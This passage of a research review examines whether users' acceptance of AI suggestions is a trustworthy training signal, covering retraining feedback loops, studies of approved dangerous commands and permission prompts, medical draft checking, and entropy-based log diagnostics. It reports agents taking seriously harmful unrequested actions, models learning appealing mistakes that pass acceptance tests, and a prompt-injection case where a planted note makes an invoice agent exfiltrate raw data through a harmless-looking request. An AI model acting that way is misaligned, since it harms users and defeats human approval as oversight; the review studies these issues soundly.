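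The main reply to these arguments is that companies rarely train on accepted suggestions alone. They can add data that the model did not influence, such as code that people wrote without it. When Ferbach and colleagues made two-thirds of the training pictures real, the ten kinds of object stayed roughly balanced, and the model's pictures still became somewhat more appealing. Wei and colleagues used 90% real pictures and got almost the same balanced result whether the user first preferred aeroplanes or cats. Their proof that this must happen requires far more real data than the experiment used. With the experiment's settings, the proof applies only if the users' picks make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. They note that it covers the worst case and that less real data is enough in practice.

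Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that even weak independent information can win in the end. Let *f*ₜ be the model's scores for different items after *t* rounds, and let *f*\* be a stable signal, such as quality, that influences users whatever the model does. If users' responses combine the two, retraining gives

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ),

where α is the strength of the stable signal, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty that discourages extreme scores. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and there is no penalty. Nine-tenths of each response then reflects the model's own previous score. Even so, the model's initial error shrinks by 10% each round, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. If β is greater than 1, the model's influence would grow without limit, but a large enough penalty stops this and leaves the items in the right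 order.

This result is good news for companies whose users judge suggestions only slightly, but its value depends on what the stable signal is. Users may consistently prefer short code or a confident tone, and retraining would move towards those preferences just as reliably as towards quality. If users' responses depend only on what the model has already suggested, α is zero and there is no stable signal to recover. The result also requires every relevant kind of item to keep appearing in the data, so it does not help with suggestions that users never see.

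Hardt also works out how much fresh data a language model needs. If 5% of each new training set comes from a fixed source of good data and the rest comes from the latest model, the difference between the model and that source shrinks by 5% per round and halves in about 14 rounds. But many companies keep their old data. If a company adds each new batch, mixed in the same proportions, to its old data and retrains on all of it, halving the difference takes more than 500,000 rounds, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

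Those figures assume that users do not favour mistakes. Suppose they accept 90% of bad suggestions and 80% of good ones, as the third user in the table did, and that 90% of the fresh data is good. If fresh data makes up a fifth of each training set, the model settles at about 83% good suggestions, slightly better than where it started, but if it makes up only a twentieth, the model settles at 38%. Both amounts prevent a complete collapse, but only the larger one prevents a decline. In a more hostile setting, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) similarly found that a limited amount of real data could not protect an image generator when some people chose training pictures to mislead it. Finding out how language models respond to many rounds of user feedback requires experiments such as *Learning through Discernment* (2026).

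A company can also test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does with its benchmark. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly rewrite their own answers or instructions and deploy only the versions that pass a test. It proves that such a test can keep average performance from falling if the test uses data the system has not seen and requires an improvement larger than the measurement error. However, a company using such a test will reject some real improvements.

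For suggestions, the test also has to measure something other than acceptance, because a version that has learned to make appealing mistakes could pass an A/B test that compares acceptance rates. Automatic checks of the code avoid that problem, but they can become less reliable as the model changes. One checker that Gupta and Joshi discuss rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

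## How often people accept suggestions that are wrong

Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong suggestions by deliberately including some errors, but they can't measure this from acceptance logs. In some studies people accepted fewer than a fifth of the planted errors, and in one they accepted 86%.

A person who accepts a wrong suggestion may have judged it carefully but lacked the knowledge or information to see the error. A company that wants better records needs to distinguish these cases from deference, because a clearer prompt may help someone who checks a suggestion but misses the error, and will do little for someone who accepts it without checking.

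### A dangerous command among routine ones

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with its coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

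Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the commands, including 800 that testers had approved, which suggests they were not especially hard to recognise. Testers caught only six that the checker missed.

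The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on real projects. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The decline over a session may also partly reflect differences between testers. Those who clicked quickly saw more prompts in the same time, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

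Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the study to explain why it was making "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, the checker replaces most permission prompts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not do it safely, but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about hidden malicious instructions.

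Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the testers' acceptance gap is unknown. The deferential user described earlier has a gap of 0.11, which was calculated from the testers' approval rate for dangerous commands and ordinary customers' approval rate for all commands. If the testers refused harmless prompts more often than customers do, their gap was smaller than 0.11.

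### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code's customers approve 97% of its requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3% of requests deserved refusal, so the rate alone doesn't show that customers are careless.

But customers reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and the user may well have a preference about how to do it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work in progress for approval of a single step. This suggests that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to refuse other things. We can't tell from this how many bad plans people approve, because nobody planted errors in them. Plans may also be wrong or unwelcome more often than commands are.

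Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Commands that run without a prompt add no approvals to the log, so the recorded approvals are not a random sample of users or commands.

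Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower, and people who use auto mode may do different work. Still, the figures show that real users working on real projects, like paid testers, sometimes approve harmful commands.

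*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

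Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. If the reports are accurate, a company cannot assume that a customer whose code acceptances are informative will be equally informative when approving actions.

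### What the prompt leaves out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares invoices for an auditor. The user has told it to send only summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks harmless, so someone could read the whole request and be unable to tell that it breaks the rule.

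To find out how much the display matters, the team gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The study also recorded decisions on safe requests, so it measures the acceptance gap directly.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Acceptance gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
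| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33.2 s |

The volunteers in each group came from the same pool, but the gap was much larger for those who had the instructions and the log than for those who had only a short description. Some acceptances that look like deference in a log may therefore happen because the prompt left out the evidence. The difference between the group with the log and the group with the statement of the overall effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, their unsafe approvals differed by 7.9 points, but the range of plausible values included zero.

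Even volunteers with the best interface approved 7 of the 40 requests whose violations were visible in the request itself, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most users do, and with only 12 decisions to make, they had little time to get tired. Even so, those who saw the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. This makes Anthropic's result more believable, although the two studies used very different commands and people.

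### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors in many health systems now receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed draft replies to 18 invented patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four.

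*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, from Medical Economics, describes four faulty drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each draft unchanged. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

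At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent any one draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in it. A user who edits a draft has therefore not necessarily checked all of it.

Records from real clinics, however, suggest that clinicians in one large New York health system did not simply accept whatever the AI drafted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 of them used AI drafts over about ten months. They used only 19.4% of the drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined the model's instructions, and clinicians preferred short, informative drafts.

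The low use rate of 19.4% could mean two things, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If it is a share of all drafts, clinicians used a draft in nearly every reply they sent. If it is a share of the messages they answered, they wrote about four in five replies without the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* fits the second reading better. It found that clinicians in live trials seldom used drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

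The quality of the drafts may explain much of this. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and doctors. AI drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A busy doctor can reject such a draft for its length without noticing the inaccuracy. Doctors can therefore reject poor drafts often and still miss errors in drafts that look good. Biro and colleagues measured only the missed errors.

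### People who check suggestions for a living

The most encouraging results come from people whose main task was to check the suggestions. In 2021, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* asked 18 clinicians to label the medical terms in patients' notes. In one part of the study, most of them received labels already filled in by software, and about 15% of those labels were wrong. They accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions, but the typical clinician accepted only 17% of the wrong ones. The acceptance gap was about 0.82, larger than the careful user's.

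Clinicians varied widely in how many wrong labels they accepted. One accepted 8% and another 58%, and the difference was unrelated to how well they had labelled notes without the software's suggestions. Some wrong labels looked plausible. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which means mental perseverance in the medical vocabulary, and ten clinicians accepted it. Clinicians who saw the software mark the wrong words as a medical term kept an average of 33% of those errors. Flags that warned of low confidence made no noticeable difference.

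Clinicians who were shown suggestions also labelled fewer terms on their own. When a term was not obvious and the software had suggested nothing for it, they labelled 58% of the terms they should have, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. Everyone who was shown suggestions believed that they had made these terms easier to label. An acceptance log would not record these omissions, because there was no suggestion to accept or reject.

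Human checking can also work well on drafts with many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

In two other studies, people formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues counted a pathologist's estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologist's estimate crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The 7% rate given earlier is those 38 as a share of all 560 assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so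 the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher.

The AI's figure also influenced the pathologists when they did not adopt it. Their final estimates gave it a weight of 0.44 and their own initial estimates a weight of 0.55. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI suggested 40%, the final estimate would be about 29%. The log would contain a corrected suggestion, but the corrected figure would still include much of the AI's error.

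*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Training on the responses of people like these would tend to make a model suggest too little.

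### Mistakes that look better than the right answer

How well people catch errors depends heavily on what they know. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of mistake in the emissions figures that participants checked. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits, such as one digit confused with another, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the accounting rules, although those rules were printed at the bottom of the screen.

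One correct figure also required a good understanding of the accounting rules, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. So on questions that depended on the rules, participants accepted a wrong figure 69% of the time and a right one 21% of the time, an acceptance gap of −0.48. The comparison involves very few tables, and the participants were members of the public rather than accountants. But they are a real example of the kind of user in the earlier retraining table who is drawn to mistakes.

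These participants may have been trying hard. They spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables, and about as long on wrong figures as on right ones. Paying more attention might not have helped, because they had misunderstood the rules they were using to judge the figures.

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies that counted planted errors directly gave the following results, including the 1990s experiment with a simulated aircraft.

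| Who checked what | Bad suggestions that got through | Good suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, one dangerous command | 86% | Not reported |
| Physicians, drafted replies to patients | About 67% | Not reported |
| Students, instructions from a flight aid | 65% | 94% |
| Volunteers, ordinary permission prompts | 55% | 92% |
| Volunteers, prompts stating the overall effect | 24% | 86% |
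| Clinicians, labels for medical terms | 17% | Over 99% |

Under the earlier rule for retraining only on accepted suggestions, one round with the clinicians' choices would multiply the odds of a good suggestion by about 5.8, compared with about 1.7 for the choices of the volunteers who saw ordinary prompts.

No experiment varied every factor that might explain the spread, and comparisons between studies mix several causes. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, but there are fewer of them.

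**Default and effort.** Code completions are the clearest case of suggestions that are rejected by default. Programmers at Microsoft accepted about one in five of Copilot's suggestions. If half of the suggestions were bad, they accepted at most 40% of the bad ones, even if every suggestion they accepted was bad. People who approve 97% of suggestions could accept every bad one. But the default cannot explain why clinicians, who could accept a label with one click, did so much better than the testers. Extra effort also made little difference to how well Beck and colleagues' participants judged suggestions.

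**Repetition.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the most direct evidence that people become less careful as prompts accumulate. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the high approval rate. The clinicians spent about three hours on hundreds of suggested labels and still corrected most of the errors. One likely reason is that labelling was their job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone doing something else.

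Rare errors may also be harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a session, had even less reason to expect a problem. But a few early mistakes may not be enough to make people more careful. When Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct or all wrong, participants treated the next seven much the same in both cases.

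**Expertise.** More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the clinicians who labelled notes accepted wrong suggestions despite their skill, and practising physicians missed most of the errors in their drafts. Experience may help most when people reach their own answer first, as the pathologists and cadets did, because they can then compare it with the suggestion.

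Experience can also change what people pay attention to. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work without approval more often, but also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. These users would seem to have stopped checking if we looked only at their approvals.

**Stakes.** The evidence is mixed on whether people take more care when a mistake could do real damage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for using the internet or other connected services, which suggests some caution. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security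 or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy use of agents could lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more freely, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The planted errors in these experiments could not hurt anyone, so the results may overstate how many mistakes people let through when the consequences are real. Many of the physicians in Biro's study sent faulty drafts to imaginary patients unchanged, while clinicians writing to real patients edited nearly every draft they sent. Those clinicians may have edited more because the patients were real, or because their drafts more obviously needed work.

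## What the pattern of accepting and rejecting can show by itself

Few companies would plant many errors in their customers' work to test for deference, but they already log which suggestions customers accept and reject. If deference left a recognisable pattern in those logs, a company could discount the affected records without testing anyone.

### Acceptance entropy

Someone who approves everything is perfectly predictable. Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory, expresses this as a number. If a user accepts a share *A* of suggestions, their acceptance entropy in bits per decision is

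*H* = −*A* log₂ *A* − (1 − *A*) log₂(1 − *A*).

Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a user's choices are, is zero for a user who always makes the same choice. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, for a user who accepts half of all suggestions.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which gives an entropy of 0.19 bits. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, which gives 0.96 bits. Anthropic infers from the first rate that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for routine commands.

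Acceptance entropy is a simple diagnostic, but not an established one. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, lists twelve earlier measures of how people rely on AI, and entropy is not among them. There is also no agreed value below which a user counts as deferential.

The entropy formula also gives the same result for 97% acceptance as for 97% rejection. If a programmer is too absorbed to look at grey suggestions, and the log counts nearly all of them as rejected, their entropy can be as low as that of someone who accepts almost everything.

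### Two users with the same entropy

The careful user from earlier accepts 95% of good suggestions and 20% of bad ones. If 96% of a model's suggestions are good, this user accepts 92% of all its suggestions. The deferential user, who accepts 97% of good suggestions and 86% of bad ones, also accepts 92% overall when only about 55% of suggestions are good.

Both users have an acceptance entropy of 0.40 bits, but fewer than 1% of the suggestions the careful user accepts are bad, compared with more than 40% for the deferential user. If each decision is independent of the last, a longer log would not help distinguish the two users, because both logs are random sequences with the same acceptance rate.

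High entropy doesn't prove that a user is judging suggestions either. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would have the highest possible entropy.

### What an outcome check adds

A company can tell the two users apart if it knows which suggestions were good, and for that it needs an outcome check. It can then calculate the mutual information between acceptance and quality, which measures how much a decision reveals about the suggestion:

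*I* = *H* − [*s* *H*(good) + (1 − *s*) *H*(bad)].

Here *s* is the share of suggestions that are good, and *H*(good) and *H*(bad) are the entropies of the user's decisions on good and on bad suggestions. The result is how much more predictable the user's decisions become once the quality of each suggestion is known.

If half of the suggestions are bad, the entropy of the careful user's decisions is 0.98 bits overall. It is 0.29 bits for good suggestions and 0.72 for bad ones, an average of 0.50. The difference between the overall figure and this average is the information each decision carries about quality, about 0.48 bits. For the deferential user, the overall figure is 0.42 and the average is 0.39, which leaves 0.03 bits. A perfect judge's decisions would each carry 1 bit. About 16 of the deferential user's decisions provide as much information as one of the careful user's.

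Mutual information, unlike the acceptance gap, also depends on the share of suggestions that are good. When 96% are good, each of the careful user's decisions provides only 0.10 bits, because there is little uncertainty to begin with about whether a suggestion is good.

The approval rate limits how much information users' decisions can carry, because mutual information can't exceed entropy. If users approve 97% of permission prompts, each decision carries at most 0.19 bits on average about whether the command was safe, even if every user is a perfect reviewer. A company may not know why its users approve nearly everything, but it can tell from the log, without checking outcomes, that each approval adds little information.

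Psychologists often use signal detection theory for the same data. It separates a person's ability to tell good from bad, called *d*′, from their general leaning towards yes or no, called *c*:

*d*′ = *z*(good) − *z*(bad), *c* = −½ [*z*(good) + *z*(bad)].

The function *z* converts each acceptance rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful user has a *d*′ of 2.5 and a *c* of −0.4, while the deferential user has a *d*′ of 0.8 and a *c* of −1.5. A negative *c* means a leaning towards acceptance. With the same *d*′ but no leaning, the deferential user would accept about 66% of good suggestions and 34% of bad ones, and their acceptance gap would be 0.31 instead of 0.11. An interface that made this person less ready to accept suggestions would help, but they would still be worse than the careful user at telling good suggestions from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden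 Bias* (2026) warns that studies which measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss shifts in this leaning.

### Deciding where to look

Entropy cannot identify a deferential user, but changes in it can suggest where to test. Suppose someone approves 90% of prompts in the first ten minutes of a session and 99% after an hour, so that their entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.08 bits. The later commands may have been safer, or the person may have stopped reading. A company that can plant only a few errors would learn more by placing some of them late in sessions like this one.

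Comparing decisions across kinds of request can also show whether a user treats them differently. Suppose a user approves all 90 requests to read a file and 5 of 10 requests to delete one. The overall approval rate is 95%, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. Within each kind, the entropy is 0 bits for reading and 1 bit for deleting, an average of 0.10 bits across the 100 requests. The difference of 0.19 bits is the mutual information between the decision and the kind of request. Calculating it requires no outcome check because the log records what each request was, but the result doesn't show whether the user refused the right deletions.

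Entropy measured from a short log can be misleading. A user who approves 97% of requests in the long run has a better than even chance of approving 20 in a row, and a log of only those 20 requests would have a measured entropy of zero.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested how well such logs predict who will accept a planted error. They built Clover, a code completion tool that works like Copilot but occasionally suggests code that doesn't fit the programmer's goal, such as decreasing a counter that should increase. They analysed the work of 55 students in a first-year programming course, who had an hour to solve one problem and did not know about the planted suggestions.

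Students who pressed Tab more often failed more of these checks (correlation 0.73). The time they spent looking at suggestions before acting was only weakly related to failure (−0.26). A company choosing whom to test could therefore reasonably start with the people who accept the most suggestions. But someone who accepts more of everything will also accept more errors, so the correlation doesn't show that these students were worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The planted suggestions also counted towards the acceptance rate, which would strengthen the correlation somewhat.

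The study also shows that the acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as an acceptance. On average, students pressed Tab and kept the suggestion as it was 17.1 times, and pressed Tab and immediately edited it 17.7 times. Clover counted the edited suggestions as rejections, and its averages imply that students accepted about a quarter of suggestions. Counting every press of Tab would raise that to about half, and would raise the entropy from roughly 0.8 to 1 bit, with no change in anyone's behaviour. Students also typed out a suggestion character by character 71 times, which some logs would record as a rejection. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably shows whether students think critically about suggestions.

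### Learning from proposals that users will probably reject

A company can also get more from its log by changing what it shows. Zhu and colleagues asked which proposals reveal most about how hard a user finds it to evaluate changes. Their equation for the chance of acceptance, introduced earlier, can be rewritten as

*P* = σ(κ[Δ*V* − ρ*g*(*d*)]),

where κ is the user's effort, Δ*V* is the value gain, *d* is the size of the change, and ρ is how strongly size puts the user off. The assistant wants to learn ρ. The Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the user's response is to a small difference in ρ, is

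κ² *g*(*d*)² *P*(1 − *P*).

In one of their examples, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the value gain equals the size of the change, and *g* squares the size. The formulas then give these results:

| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

A user's response to a small or huge change reveals little, because anyone can evaluate a small change and nearly everyone rejects a huge one. The response is hardest to predict at a size of 2, where acceptance and rejection are equally likely, but slightly larger changes are more informative because ρ affects the response more. Zhu and colleagues call the most informative size the information frontier. They prove that, under mild conditions, users are more likely to reject a proposal of this size than accept it.

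An assistant that learned only to win acceptances would avoid proposals likely to be rejected, even when a rejection would reveal what the user wants. In one simulation, the assistant had two chances to guide a user towards one of two goals without knowing which the user preferred. It could propose a goal immediately or first propose a step towards one of them, which the user would probably reject if it led the wrong way. Zhu and colleagues' planner always proposed the step first and reached the preferred goal 81.5% of the time. A planner that considered only the immediate benefit never proposed the step first, and reached the preferred goal 55% of the time. The advantage depends on users finding distant proposals hard to evaluate. In another task, when users could evaluate them easily, Zhu and colleagues' planner did no better than simpler methods.

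The result assumes that users reject large changes by default. If inattentive users are instead more likely to accept large changes, as they may be with an agent's saved edits, the sign of the size term reverses, and the most informative proposals become those the user will probably accept. In both cases, the assistant learns how hard the user finds it to evaluate suggestions, but not whether any particular suggestion was good.

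### Recording the user's own answer first

If a doctor and an AI agree on a diagnosis, the doctor may have followed the AI or reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose two doctors each agree with the AI in 81 of 100 cases. The first had reached the AI's answer before seeing it in 75 cases and switched to it in 6, while the second had reached it in 40 and switched in 41. Their final decisions alone would not show this difference, so researchers usually ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about 90% of the studies it reviewed did this.

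Campagner and colleagues applied the method to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence varied widely. With MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were almost seven times the odds that they switched to the correct one. A high agreement rate can therefore make it hard to see when clinicians are being stubborn, as well as when they are deferring to the AI.

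Once people have committed to an answer, their reactions to advice are weak evidence of whether the advice is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the human and AI answers separate. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. The researchers calculated, using answers from people who had worked without AI, that this would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. A company that trained on such answers would know that people who agreed with the AI were not deferring to it, because nobody had seen its answer.

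However, people and AI can make the same mistakes independently. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person agreed with the AI 53% of the time. In cases where the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also needed a second person for about a fifth to a half of cases.

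Asking programmers to write their own code before seeing a completion would remove most of the reason to have an assistant. A company could instead withhold a small random sample of suggestions and compare them with what programmers wrote. The comparison would be imperfect, since there are often several good ways to write a function. Getting the user's own answer is easier for approval prompts, because users could say in advance which kinds of action they would allow.

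People also dislike having to answer first. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first reduced overreliance on AI, but people preferred designs that didn't require it and trusted them more.

### Asking for a written reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a different request in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes drafting a data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of the suggestions flawed. One cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and the other three recommended an irrelevant data source, a mistaken interpretation of results and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

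The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and another 65 to do the same and write a brief reason each time. One student in the second group did not finish.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Acceptance gap | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Acceptance entropy | 0.84 bits | 0.95 bits |
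| Mutual information | 0.02 bits | 0.17 bits |

The last three rows can be calculated from the acceptance rates. Asking for a reason made each decision about seven times as informative but barely changed the entropy, so a company tracking only the entropy would have missed most of the improvement.

Among students who did not simply accept everything, those who wrote reasons typically spent 297 seconds on the eight decisions, while those who gave no reasons spent 121. The extra time comes to about 22 seconds per suggestion, which would add more than half an hour to the day of a programmer who approves 100 commands. A company might ask for reasons only on a few decisions that it wants to use for training.

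Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. Extra clicks alone did not seem to help. About 31% of the students who decided on each suggestion separately accepted all eight, compared with 32% of a third group who could accept everything with one click. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight, but the difference from the first group was not quite statistically significant.

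Many of the students' reasons lacked detail. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments such as "worth adding", and some who rejected them repeated "Not really necessary" for each one. Students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that its facts might be wrong, and 18 objected solely because it didn't suit their argument. A model trained on those rejections could learn to avoid evidence against the user's position rather than made-up evidence.

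Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so Tao and colleagues caution against using the acceptance rates to estimate everyday behaviour. The students may also have found it easier to write eight reasons once than to do so every day.

### Forced pauses

Software can instead stop people from responding too quickly. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Buçinca and colleagues tested obstacles such as timers and checklists on about 200 people recruited online. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people performed better with these obstacles than with explanations of the AI's reasoning.

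A forced pause before each approval is easy to build and takes little time. Five seconds before each of 100 approvals would add about eight minutes. But a user can wait without reading, and the log would look the same either way. Forced pauses would also make response times less useful, because they would hide the very fast approvals that might suggest someone had not looked.

Participants disliked the obstacles. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist, told Communications of the ACM that he expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate them, but that users of everyday products usually abandon software that demands more thought. In Buçinca's study, people already inclined to think carefully benefited most. If the same is true of people who use coding assistants, forced pauses would improve the records of careful users more than the records of deferential users. Making the pauses optional would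 probably widen that difference, since careful users would be more likely to leave them on.

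## Whether higher acceptance goes with better results

Acceptance would still be a useful measure if the models whose suggestions people accept most often were also the ones that help them most, even if a company cannot tell which users judged a suggestion. Testing this requires measuring what people achieve separately from what they accept, and few studies have measured both.

### Acceptance and task time in RealHumanEval

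In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people spend 35 minutes solving short programming problems in a browser-based code editor they had built. Some participants had no AI, some had a chat window, and others had code completions, which appeared in grey after two seconds without typing. The study used seven models: CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 for completions, and chat versions of those three plus GPT-4o. The models received the problem description only if the participant typed it in, because a real assistant isn't given an exact description of what a programmer wants. A problem counted as solved only when the code passed hidden tests.

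Participants saw 5,204 completions and accepted an average of 11.3%. People without AI took about 400 seconds per problem.

| Model | Average time per problem, compared with no AI | Completions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

The times combine people who had completions with people who had chat. CodeLlama-34b saved people more than a minute compared with the smaller CodeLlama model, but they accepted its completions about half as often. The three models rank in the same order by acceptance rate as by helpfulness rating, but in a different order by time.

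Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b's completions. Among those who suggested improvements, 54% of the people using CodeLlama-34b said it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Its completions were often unrelated to the preceding code or in the wrong programming language. A completion in the wrong language is easy to reject, so a model could produce many of them without slowing anyone down much. The researchers also point to delay in chat, where CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as the other models. That might explain why people copied code from slightly fewer of its chat answers, but not why they accepted so few of its completions.

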